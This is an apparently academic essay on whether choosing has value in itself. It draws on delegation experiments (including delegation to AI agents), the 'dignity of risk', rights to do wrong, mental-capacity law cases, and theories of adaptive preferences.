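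The experiment has two steps. In the first, a person chooses ten times between lottery A and lottery B. Lottery A always gives a 25 percent chance of 600 points and a 75 percent chance of 1,600, so it is worth 1,350 points on average. Lottery B gives an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, and the size of the larger prize changes each time. Someone who takes A when the larger prize is 2,200 and B when it is 2,300 must be roughly indifferent between the lotteries at some prize in that range, and further choices narrow the range. A few of the ten choices also test whether the person is consistent.

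In the second step, the person faces lottery A and the version of B that she should like equally. Either she chooses between them or an anonymous participant chooses for her. That participant gets a fixed payment, and so has no reason to favour either lottery. She decides ten times between "I choose", at a price that varies, and "I delegate", which is free. Sometimes the price is negative, so she gets a bonus for choosing. Someone who cares only about the lotteries should delegate whenever choosing costs money and choose whenever it earns a bonus.

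Most people didn't behave like this. On average, the 1,422 people would pay 67 points to choose, or 5.0 percent of the lottery's expected value. Just over half (53.8 percent) would pay to choose, and they would give up an average of 14 percent of the expected value. Another 27.1 percent would pay an average of 9 percent to have the other person choose, and the remaining 19.1 percent were indifferent.

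People's preferences between the lotteries seem to explain little of the premium they would pay to choose. Freundt and colleagues excluded 370 people whose indifference point they couldn't find. For the 49 percent of the rest who had chosen most consistently in the first step, they calculated that picking the better lottery could add less than 1 percent to its value, but the average premium was 5.6 percent. When 743 people who had kept the choice made it, 49.3 percent took lottery A and 50.7 percent took B, as one would expect if neither was better. People who trusted others less were no more willing to pay, so fear of a careless delegate probably isn't the explanation either.

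Many people would pay much less than the average. The median was only 12 points, less than 1 percent of the lottery's value. The average premium is about 7 percent of the difference between lottery A's two prizes, less than half of the 15 percent Ana would need to justify ignoring the adviser. Those who wanted to choose would pay about 18 percent on average, which would be enough. But 67 points was worth less than seven pence. Students in a laboratory gave similar results with higher stakes, though their median was zero and the stakes were still only a few Swiss francs. We can't infer from the experiment what people would give up to choose a career, which they have many more reasons to care about than a lottery.

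### A person or a coin

Freundt and colleagues then replaced the anonymous participant with a coin toss, and the average premium fell by half. The change should have made little difference if people simply enjoy choosing, or want to avoid leaving the choice to something outside their control.

| | Another person would choose | A coin would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,422 | 195 |
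| Average premium, in points | 67 | 33 |
| Average premium among the most consistent people | 76 | 15 |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Indifferent | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 31.3% |

The premium with the coin was too small to distinguish from zero among the most consistent people, whose indifference is least in doubt. There were only 97 of them, so this is weak evidence that the premium disappears altogether. But it suggests that much of what people pay for is keeping another person from deciding for them. A coin can't claim authority over anyone, just as the burst pipe didn't wrong Ana, so this result fits the authority view quite well.

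Freundt and colleagues are more cautious. Someone who leaves the choice to a coin may think she has kept control, because she chose to toss it. Others may dislike randomness itself, which would explain their paying to avoid both the coin and an unpredictable stranger. That dislike can't explain why they would pay more to avoid the stranger than the coin, unless they also minded not knowing the stranger's odds of picking each lottery. The experiment also compares choosing only with delegating, so a premium could mean that choosing is good, that having someone else choose is bad, or both.

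Another limit is that everyone had to decide *whether* to delegate. A person might prefer choosing to delegating, but most prefer to be given a lottery without being asked. She would then be like Velleman's dinner guest, who would rather accept the invitation than refuse it but would most like not to have been invited.

### Judging other people's menus

The hospital experiment by Ferreira and colleagues removes the expectation of choosing better in another way, because people judged the menus of imaginary patients and had nothing to gain themselves. For each pair of menus, they said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which patient had the better insurance plan overall. An answer counted as valuing freedom for itself if the person preferred the plan with more freedom even though its best hospital was no better. Nearly half of the answers that could have met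 this test did.

Some of these answers are hard to explain by the usefulness of having options. In several comparisons, one patient could choose among three hospitals, and the other had a single hospital that was better than all three. A third of the people who saw at least one such comparison preferred the three hospitals. They can't have been thinking that the patient might change his mind, because the single hospital scored higher on both staff and comfort.

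The answers also bear on the conditions in the formal proofs. Counting rules of the kind Pattanaik and Xu called naive best described how 68 percent of people judged freedom. But when each patient had only one hospital, and one hospital was clearly better, 42 percent said the patient with the better hospital had more freedom of choice. That conflicts with Gustafsson's Parity condition and agrees with what Sen said about *Cymbeline*. It may also mean that many people don't separate how free someone is from how well things are going for them.

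This second possibility matters for the headline result. In one comparison, both patients could use two good hospitals, and one patient could also use a terrible one that scored 20 and 30 out of 100. About 1,660 answers counted as valuing freedom here, but only about 1,200 people thought the plan with the extra hospital was better. At least 450 of the answers must have come from people who thought the plan without it offered more freedom and was better. Perhaps they thought a terrible hospital gets in the way of choosing, or perhaps they used "freedom" to mean quality. Either way, they weren't saying that an unused option is good to have.

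People also answered the question about freedom before they said which plan was better overall, which may have encouraged them to take freedom into account. They were judging policies for others and did not have to give up anything themselves. The results are good evidence that people don't follow the best-member rule when they judge a menu, but weaker evidence about how much anyone would give up for a larger one.

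### When people would rather not choose

In a 2020 laboratory experiment, Le Lec and Tarroux found that people valued a menu less than the item they liked best on it. Under the best-member rule, the two should be valued equally, and if choice adds value, the menu should be worth more. The participants may have feared picking the wrong thing. Ferreira and colleagues argue that the experiment doesn't test concern for freedom, because the participants chose their own menus and nobody restricted them. Similarly, Ana would be using her freedom if she booked a table at a vegetarian restaurant to keep herself away from hamburgers. The finding still counts against the idea that people always want the larger menu.

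People also give up choices when they expect to do badly. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, had 77 students draw cards for money under two automated managers. One manager let them choose the deck, and the other told them which deck to use. In the easy version, students only had to learn which deck paid best, and 85 percent preferred the manager that let them choose. In the hard version, they had to discover a long sequence of decks, which most couldn't do. The controlling manager did moderately well, and 56 percent preferred it.

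An earlier experiment by the same group tested how much pay people would give up for choice. When a job with choice paid $8 and one without choice paid $9, 64 percent took the job with choice. When the job with choice paid only $1, about 93 percent took the $9 job without it. People would behave this way if choosing were one good among others, and the result counts against the view that most people would refuse to trade it for money. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that losses draw attention away from the value of choosing. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that the premium people put on choosing was at least as large when they faced losses as when they faced gains, so the size of the sacrifice may matter more than whether people think of it as a loss.

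### Handing decisions to AI

The coin result raises the question of whether people mind less when a machine decides for them. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let the same people delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. People delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of AI were the main obstacle, they should have preferred the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that "algorithm aversion" may largely be a wish to decide for oneself. Hüholt (2026) similarly found that more people wanted to delegate a moral decision when the agent was an AI rather than a human. In a moral decision, though, people may also want to avoid responsibility, and a machine can't think badly of them for doing so.

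People's willingness to delegate also depends on what the algorithm is trying to do. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, in *trust in interactions with ai systems*, report that most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it picked whichever paid most on average. Fewer would delegate to an algorithm that used their earlier choices to predict what they would choose themselves. This is surprising if people keep decisions mainly because they want the results to match their own tastes. Perhaps they doubted that the algorithm could predict their choices, or saw less point in having a machine imitate them. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' actual choices doesn't seem to have been the main reason.

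People may also accept a lot of help as long as they make the final decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiating in groups could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser, some because it left them in full control, although groups gained most with delegates. The experimenters suggest that people accepted more effort and lower earnings to keep control, but they proposed this after seeing the results, and other participants said that they didn't trust AI at all. The experiment didn't make the delegate's results equal to the person's own, as Freundt and colleagues did with the lotteries, so distrust could explain much of the preference.

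Sometimes people want to do an activity themselves as well as control its result. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about using AI agents in everyday life and work, calls this the "experiential value" of taking part, and gives learning, creative work and personal decisions as examples. The same issue arises with Nozick's result machine, since someone may want to write her own wedding speech even if she would approve every word of the machine's version. Because the survey asked what people would prefer, it doesn't measure how much they would give up to take part.

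### From wanting a choice to having reason to want it

None of these experiments could prove that choosing is valuable. People want many things that do them no good, and if wanting to choose proved that choosing was good, the 27 percent who would pay not to choose would prove that it was bad. A defender of the intrinsic view can say that these people give up something valuable to avoid something unpleasant, but an instrumentalist can say that people who pay to choose get nothing of value for their money.

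The results help narrow down the debunking argument, on which people mistake a useful habit for a value. On one version, people pay to choose because they wrongly believe they will get a better result. The lottery experiment counts strongly against this version, since neither lottery was better, and so does the evidence that people knew they were losing money to the algorithms. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues favour a different version, on which choosing has become rewarding because it so often leads to good results, or because people learn more from outcomes they bring about themselves. People could then go on enjoying choice even when they knew it gained them nothing.

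The coin result is harder to explain on this second version. Someone with a general habit of choosing should want to choose at least as much when the alternative is a coin flip, which uses no information about her, as when it is another person. A debunker could reply that people have a separate habit of resisting *other people's* control, because other people often have interests of their own. That is plausible, but it explains the result by a concern with who is in charge, rather than by a simple mistake about who chooses better. Defenders of the authority view say people have reason for that concern, and the experiments can't show whether they are right.

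The experiments are more informative about how much people differ. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) found that the wish to choose was widespread in nine countries but much stronger in some than in others. Within countries, it was stronger among people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity. By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues found that people in ten countries judged hospital menus in much the same way. People may largely agree that patients should have a choice but differ in how much they would pay to have one themselves.

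This variation supports Scanlon's distinction between what a choice is worth to a particular person and the standard value we give it when we argue about rules. A rule that makes everyone choose would burden the quarter or so who would pay to avoid choosing, at least if they feel the same way about more important decisions as they do about lotteries. Letting people delegate would suit them better, and they would still decide whether to delegate. Ana's adviser can't use their example to defend the call to the landlord, because everyone in the lottery experiment who let somebody else choose had agreed to it.

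## The right to make one's own mistakes

Nobody in the lottery experiment could make a mistake, because neither lottery was better for them. A right to choose matters most to people others expect to choose badly, and in the early 1970s that included nearly everyone with an intellectual disability. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the standard term of the time, Perske (1972) argued that protecting these people from every danger could demean them. Perske ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha and had toured Denmark and Sweden to study their services.

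### What Perske saw

Perske wrote that services for people with intellectual disabilities in the United States had found clever ways to remove nearly all risk from their clients' lives by limiting where they went, what work they did and whether they met the opposite sex. Some local governments required an outside fire escape, special exits and special wiring before a small group of clients could live in a two-storey house, though a professional with a family of the same size could move in without any of these.

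In Stockholm, young people with intellectual disabilities belonged to clubs with college students. To become full members, they had to learn to find their own way to the clubroom in the city centre. Club leaders took them to unfamiliar districts and left them to get home alone, or arranged to be "called away" in the middle of an outing. In a workshop in Örebro, fifteen deaf young men with intellectual disabilities worked on heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so their foreman taught them to watch for it.

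Perske thought overprotection held back people's development, hurt their sense of dignity and made other people think less of them. He thought we rarely see people with intellectual disabilities as courageous partly because they seldom get the chance to show courage. When a ten-year-old boy wandered away from an American institution in freezing weather, two teenage residents asked to join the search. Staff took some time to approve, and the teenagers found the boy. Another 75 adolescents who lived there might also have been able to help.

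The essay is weak evidence about how dangerous this was, because Perske gives no injury figures and says only that "for the most part" the workers were as safe as their foremen expected. But his remark that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety" had a lasting influence. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* connects his work with later efforts to plan services around what disabled people want for themselves.

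### Four claims in one phrase

People who speak of the dignity of risk may mean any of four things, which different views of choice support.

| Claim | View that best supports it | Does it hold if the mistake teaches nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from mistakes | Instrumental | No |
| Safety has costs that protectors overlook | Instrumental | Yes, if the costs are large enough |
| Shielding people from ordinary risks insults them | Scanlon's, through symbolic value | Yes, if others may take the same risks |
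| People have a right to choose badly | Authority | Yes |

Suppose Luis is 88 and lives in a care home. He likes to walk alone to the shop every morning, and his doctor expects him to have a fatal fall within the year. He would learn nothing from that fall, so Mill's argument about practice gives no reason to let him go. But if he stays in, he loses the exercise, the conversation at the shop and the pleasure of running his own day. Staff are held responsible for his falls but not his boredom, so they are likely to underestimate these losses. An instrumentalist will let him go if the losses are worse for him than the risk, and will otherwise keep him in.

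Keeping Luis indoors also insults him if other people are allowed to walk on the same icy pavements. The insult would mostly disappear if the town closed the pavements to everyone. The authority view is the only one on which Luis may go even if the walk is bad for him on balance and stopping him would insult nobody. On the intrinsic view, his choosing the walk has some value, but that doesn't settle whether to let him go, because a fatal fall would also end all his later choices.

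Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to their abilities, and left staff to judge how much that was. He didn't defend a right to choose badly. The club leaders who arranged to be called away were deciding what was good for the members without telling them. Shiffrin would probably call this paternalistic, like the refusal to help with a friend's shelves. Taking risks can be good for people, but they may object when someone secretly arranges the risks for them.

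### Waldron on the right to do wrong

In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people can have a right to act wrongly, which sounds even stranger than a right to make mistakes. One of his examples is a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Waldron thinks the winner acts wrongly but still has a right not to be stopped.

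Pomona College's class notes *Rights to Do Wrong* explain how this is possible by distinguishing liberties from claim-rights. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim-right if other people have a duty to her, such as a duty not to interfere. The lottery winner has a claim-right against interference but no liberty to be so selfish. Ana usually has both, since she breaks no duty by opening a bakery that fails. Her right to make mistakes is therefore easier to defend than the right Waldron defends.

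A Pomona College outline of Waldron's article separates his claim that there *can* be a right to do wrong from his stronger claim that there *must* be one, given what rights are. Rights protect choices about important matters, where people can go badly wrong. A right that covered only good or harmless choices would leave people free to decide little that matters. The same reasoning applies to mistakes. If Ana's right to choose her work covered only sensible careers, the adviser could ring the landlord whenever the bakery didn't look sensible.

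*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) replies that people don't need such a right to be autonomous. It argues that some permitted actions are morally better than others, so people can make significant choices and develop their characters without doing anything wrong. Someone could similarly close off every career likely to bankrupt Ana and leave her ten good ones. She would still have a lot to decide, but no say in which careers were on the list. The paper attributes the intuition that people have a right to do wrong to a principle of caution. Caution is a good reason for Ana's adviser to hold back, but it becomes weaker as advisers improve, as does the instrumentalist's appeal to unreliable advisers.

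### From best interests to will and preferences

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to act on them, for example by signing a lease. Mental capacity is skill at making decisions, which varies from person to person. *General comment No. 1* (2014) of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the article to mean that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity.

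The Committee rejects three common tests for who may make their own decisions: a person's diagnosis, how bad the consequences of the decision seem, and whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. It objects that countries discriminate against disabled people when applying the last test, and that the test wrongly assumes assessors can tell what is going on in somebody's mind. It wants countries to offer people help with decisions, which they may refuse, and to stop appointing others to decide in their "best interests". If nobody can discover what a person wants even after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Countries must also protect people from threats and manipulation while respecting their right to "take risks and make mistakes".

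The comment originally described substitute decision-making by three features joined by "and". The United Nations (2018) corrected this to "or", so a system now counts if it has any one of them, for example if it removes legal capacity for a single decision. The Committee has not softened its position since. In 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

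The hardest case for the Committee is someone whose wishes conflict. Suppose a man wants to live but refuses antibiotics because of a delusion that they are poison. Respecting his refusal would defeat what he wants most, but forcing the antibiotics on him is what the Committee opposes. The Committee says to interpret a person's will when it is unclear, but this man's wishes are clear and incompatible. Even a soft paternalist would overrule him, as with the man at Mill's bridge.

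### C and the dialysis

England and Wales still use a test of mental capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is assumed to have capacity until someone shows otherwise, and others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. A person can't be treated as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". But if a person lacks capacity, others must decide in that person's best interests. The Committee would protect everyone's right to make mistakes, whereas the Act protects it only for people who pass the test.

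In 2015, a woman known as C had kidney failure after a suicide attempt and refused dialysis. According to the judge, quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), she would almost inevitably die without dialysis and would probably live with it, though there was a growing possibility that she would need it for the rest of her life. The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which handles cases about adults' mental capacity, to rule that she could not make the decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *The "socialite" who rejected life saving treatment* (2015) reports the hospital's argument that her refusal itself revealed a state of mind that made her incapable of deciding.

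MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, began from the rule that a capable adult may refuse treatment even if it would save her life. He was not satisfied that the hospital had proved that C lacked capacity, so she could refuse. He also described C's life at length, including its "impulsive and self-centred decision making". BioEdge's *The socialite and her dialysis machine* reprints the passage. Newspapers gave the description a lot of attention, but 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015) defends it as an attempt to examine C's whole personality to judge her capacity.

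That kind of evidence helps someone like C, because it makes a refusal that doctors find bizarre easier to recognise as her own. But it might count against a cautious, dutiful patient who refuses the same treatment for the first time in her life. The Act doesn't require people's mistakes to be in character, so a court has to treat a surprising choice as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of incapacity. University Hospital Southampton's *Unwise decisions* similarly warns staff not to let their humane wish for a good outcome override evidence that a patient can decide.

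### Should a riskier choice require more competence?

MacDonald quoted a 1992 judgment by Lord Donaldson on the right to refuse treatment. In the same judgment, Lord Donaldson said that more serious decisions require greater capacity. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a sliding scale of competence in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that when we decide how competent a patient must be to make a choice, we balance respect for her self-determination against protection of her well-being. The worse the likely harm from the choice, the more competence we should demand. A patient with mild dementia might then be competent to accept a safe operation that would save her life but not to refuse it.

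Critics, including Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, find it odd that a patient could be competent to consent to an operation but not to refuse it, since she needs to understand the same facts either way. Defenders answer that the two decisions have different consequences. Ian Wilks compared the patient to a tightrope walker who may be competent to cross with a safety net but not without one. But removing the net makes a fall more serious without making her any worse at walking, so a critic can say that she is taking a bigger risk with the same skill. Stopping her for that reason would override a competent choice, which is hard paternalism even if we call her incompetent.

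The sliding scale would also let others take a decision away from Ana more easily the more it matters to her life, even though careers and marriages are the decisions people most want to make for themselves.

There is a better way for risk to matter. Serious decisions are sometimes more complicated, and a complicated decision requires more understanding. More importantly, we are never certain whether somebody is competent, and the cost of a wrong assessment depends on what may happen. Let p be the chance that a patient is competent, W how bad it is to override a competent patient, and H how bad it is to let an incompetent one come to harm. Overriding her refusal is then the lesser risk if

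(1 − p) × H > p × W.

Suppose W is 1 and p is 0.9. If she is refusing treatment for a minor infection and H is 2, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.9, so the doctors should respect her refusal. If she will die without treatment and H is 50, the left side is 5, which is more than 0.9. But if a second interview raises p to 0.99, the left side falls to 0.5, and they should again respect her refusal. She is no more competent than before, and the level of competence she needs is the same, but the doctors now have the stronger evidence they needed. They can also accept her consent to a safe operation after fewer questions, because they risk very little if they are wrong about her competence.

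A defender of the authority view can accept most of this reasoning, because H counts only if the patient has no authority to refuse. But if H were 1,000, even 99 percent certainty that a patient was competent would not be enough, and hardly anybody could refuse life-saving treatment. The Mental Capacity Act avoids this because it treats people as competent unless they more likely than not lack capacity, whatever the danger. Some patients will therefore die because a court wrongly thought them competent. This is a serious harm, but a court that demanded near-certainty would take the decision from almost every patient with a history of mental illness, including many who are able to make it. It seems best for doctors and judges to investigate more carefully when the danger is greater, but to apply the same standard of competence to everyone.

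### X at the airport

Unlike C's doctors, who doubted her competence, the police in a 2026 case accepted that a woman known as X could understand and weigh her decision to return to her husband abroad. They still asked a judge to stop her. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026), X had escaped from her husband and given detailed, consistent accounts of his abuse, which she never withdrew. She later insisted that she was going back of her own free will, but Devon and Cornwall Police feared that he would kill her and that threats and family pressure had overwhelmed her. She had booked a coach to Heathrow and was due to fly that evening.

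The police telephoned an out-of-hours judge and asked for a short ban on X leaving England and Wales. A detective sergeant said the ban would give her "some breathing space". By the next hearing, she was working with the police and support agencies, and accepted that the journey would probably have ended in her death. Mr Justice Hayden wrote that she had begun to reclaim her autonomy. He thought a court that deferred to her distorted decision in the name of autonomy would have abdicated its responsibility to her.

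Most defenders of the authority view can agree, since coercion had made X's choice less than voluntary. The order was also temporary, so X could still fly a few weeks later, whereas if she had flown then, she might never have been able to come back. A short delay is much easier to justify than a permanent ban when the mistake would be irreversible and the delay would not be.

C's case was different because she was refusing every session of dialysis. To wait a month before acting on her refusal, her doctors would have had to treat her against her will for that month.

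The judge's evidence that X was recovering her autonomy included her agreement with the police about the danger. That agreement is reasonable evidence, but it can't be the test, because then she could prove she was free only by agreeing to stay away. X might have listened to everyone, spent a month away from the threats and still wanted to join her son, who was living with her husband. A court that respects her right to make mistakes would then have to consider whether the decision was now hers. It is harder to know what to do when pressure has shaped what a person wants over many years.

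### Agreement as a reason to stop checking

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court had to decide when people who lack mental capacity can agree to live under restrictions. Since the 2014 ruling in *Cheshire West*, such people had counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even when they were content. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026) explains that this status gave them two independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge the arrangements in court.

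The UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, according to its *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). The court held that someone without capacity may still give "valid consent" if she has a basic awareness of how she lives and can communicate whether she is happy with it. It also held that judges must look at the whole situation, including how normal the setting is, instead of applying a single test.

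This sounds like the UN Committee's view, since it gives weight to the wishes of people who fail a capacity test. Yet the three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, 2026). Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, fears that staff will misread people who don't speak, and that residents who depend on their carers will be afraid to say they are unhappy. The judges anticipated some of these concerns and instructed that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, 2026).

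The charities' worry is reasonable because treating a resident's apparent contentment behind a locked door as consent can remove the outside checks on the people who locked it, and those people have an interest in finding her content. In C's case, by contrast, respecting her refusal of dialysis limited what the hospital could do to her. A government could respect the resident's wishes about where she lives and still send someone independent to ask her about them.

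### Risk, neglect and other people

Australian law now includes something close to the dignity of risk. The Aged Care Act 2024 took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Australian Government's *A new rights-based Aged Care Act* (2025) sets out its Statement of Rights. Older people in government-funded care have a right to make decisions about their own lives, with support if they need it, and to "take personal risks", including for their quality of life, social lives and sexual relationships. They also have a right to safe, good-quality care and to freedom from neglect. Older people can complain to a Complaints Commissioner if a provider ignores these rights. A year after the Act began, Hawkesbury Gazette's *Your care, your choices* (2026) urged older residents to learn that they could complain.

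A care home could try to use one of these rights as an excuse for neglecting another. Suppose Luis lives in Australia, and his care home has no spare staff to walk with him and hasn't repaired the handrail on its front steps. If he falls on the steps, the manager can't excuse the broken rail by saying that Luis has a right to take risks. He chose to walk to the shop, but the home should still have given him a safe way out of the building. And if he would gladly have taken a companion but nobody offered one, he didn't choose to walk alone. Scanlon's account explains why, since on that account it matters whether people choose under good enough conditions, not only whether they chose. The home respects Luis's choice when it offers help that he is free to turn down, whereas merely leaving him alone may be a way to save money.

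His walks also affect other people. A carer may hurt her back lifting him after a fall, and a driver may have to swerve to avoid him. But if every effect on others counted against a person's sovereignty, nobody would have any sovereignty. C could refuse dialysis even though her daughters stood to lose their mother.

It helps to ask what Luis's choices would require of other people. To respect his decision to walk, the staff have to leave the door open, and they may worry about him. He can reasonably expect them to bear that burden. If he smokes in bed, he endangers everyone in the building, so the home can stop him for their sake without judging what is good for him. If he wants two carers to follow him at a distance all morning, he is asking for a service, which the home can weigh against other residents' needs. It can refuse that request without denying that the decision to walk is his.

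## Whether choices formed under constraint carry authority

Luis has never stopped wanting his morning walk. But suppose the care home had kept its front door locked for ten years, and by the time a new manager unlocked it, he no longer wanted to go out. He says, sincerely, that he prefers being indoors. The manager could leave him there out of respect for his choice, but he may prefer being indoors only because he couldn't get out. It would be odd if keeping the door locked for long enough made locking it acceptable.

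Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person's limited options have shaped it. Such preferences pose a difficulty for the authority view, according to which other people should accept a competent adult's decisions about her own life without asking how she formed her preferences.

### The fox, the widows and the brick kiln

The term "adaptive preference" comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

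LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that a preference is adaptive in Elster's sense when a person unconsciously gives up a wish because being unable to fulfil it is uncomfortable. People who have had very little all their lives may never have formed the wish. Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although the widows tended to be in worse health.

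In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also met Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot, and Jayamma, who did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay and never complained.

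Nussbaum rejects two simple responses to these women. One is to count everyone's existing preferences equally, so Jayamma's wages could stay as they were because she accepted them. The other is to work out what is good for people and ignore what they want, so it would not matter that the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes.

These women may not all have had adaptive preferences, though. Jayamma may have thought her wages unfair, or would have if she had seen any point in thinking about it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, says we should always ask what alternative a person prefers something to. A fox who walks away from grapes he can't reach has adapted his preferences only if he wouldn't want them even if he could reach them. Similarly, a woman who would rather be a man's third wife than stay unmarried in her community might still prefer to be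 a man's only wife if her community allowed it.

### Three tests for a suspect preference

Suppose Ana wanted to run a bakery as a girl, but the council in her home town never rented shops to women. By the time she was twenty, she had stopped wanting to. She now lives in a city where women run plenty of shops, and she prefers her job in insurance to running a bakery. She says she would prefer it even if the council had rented shops to women. We could test whether her preference carries authority by asking how it formed, whether it conflicts with a flourishing life, or whether injustice caused it.

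Elster judges a preference by how it formed. He contrasts adaptive preferences with "character planning", in which people deliberately learn to want what they can get. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two differ but thinks Elster never says exactly how. The difference can't just be that one process is unconscious, since hardly anyone consciously cultivates a desire for food or sleep. It can't be whether the person approves of the preference either. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who doesn't want to wash the dishes, but whose upbringing has made her want to be free of such disobedient wishes. Her approval of obedience seems less her own than her dislike of washing the dishes.

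Colburn answers that adaptive preferences depend on a "covert" influence, which has to stay hidden from the person. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realises that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that a person could learn what really caused her liking for ice cream and keep it anyway. What caused a preference may have little to do with what justifies it. If Ana learned why she had lost interest in bakeries, she might still point out that the office has better hours. Colburn seems open to adding that a preference is suspect only if the person would reject it on learning its cause. But the more thoroughly the town shaped Ana, the less likely she is to reject the resulting preference, so the most worrying cases would not count as suspect.

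The second test concerns what the preference is for. Nussbaum lists things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as being healthy and safe from violence, and she thinks policy should not rely on preferences that conflict with this list. Serene Khader also considers a preference's history. She calls a preference "inappropriately adaptive" if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. Ana's preference passes easily, because working in insurance is compatible with a good life.

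Enoch proposes the third test, which counts a preference as less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it. His main example is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, in a society that expects this of women. She may approve of the sacrifice wholeheartedly, but Enoch thinks this may only show how deep the oppression goes. He accepts that if another woman made the same sacrifice out of pure love, where nobody expected it, her choice could be entirely her own.

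The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years and the victim comes to love playing it, Enoch sees nothing wrong with that love. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree. He also allows that a person can later make a suspect preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

The tests give different verdicts when we change Ana's history.

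| Ana's history | How it formed | Flourishing | Injustice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town barred women from running shops, and she stopped wanting one without noticing why | Suspect | Not suspect | Suspect |
| The town barred women from running shops, and she knowingly taught herself to like office work | Not suspect | Not suspect | Suspect, unless she has made the preference her own |
| A flour allergy ruled out baking, and she stopped wanting to bake without noticing why | Suspect | Not suspect | Not suspect |
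| Nobody limited her, but she goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs | Not suspect | Suspect, judging only by what she prefers | Not suspect |

Nussbaum and Khader might both find nothing wrong with Ana's preference in the last row, Nussbaum because Ana could eat if she wanted to, and Khader because no bad conditions shaped the preference. In the third row, an allergy hardly seems to give anyone more right to overrule Ana's choice of career, even if she has deceived herself about how much she would have liked baking. In the first row, because Ana ended up wanting something respectable, the flourishing test doesn't account for what the town did to her. Enoch's test handles both of these cases better.

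But injustice can also lead people to preferences that seem fully their own. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, imagines a gay man in a violently homophobic society who likes to solve his problems by himself. He can't stop the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. It would be strange to treat this preference as any less his because oppression caused it.

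Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's test is circular. He imagines a society that offers women only caring roles and rewards men for pursuing their own interests. Everyone comes to want the role they get. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are suspect, which by Enoch's test depends on whether the society is oppressive. The circularity is a problem in this case but not in Ana's home town, where refusing to rent shops to women is unjust whatever the women there want. Enoch expects that we can usually rely on clear injustices like this one.

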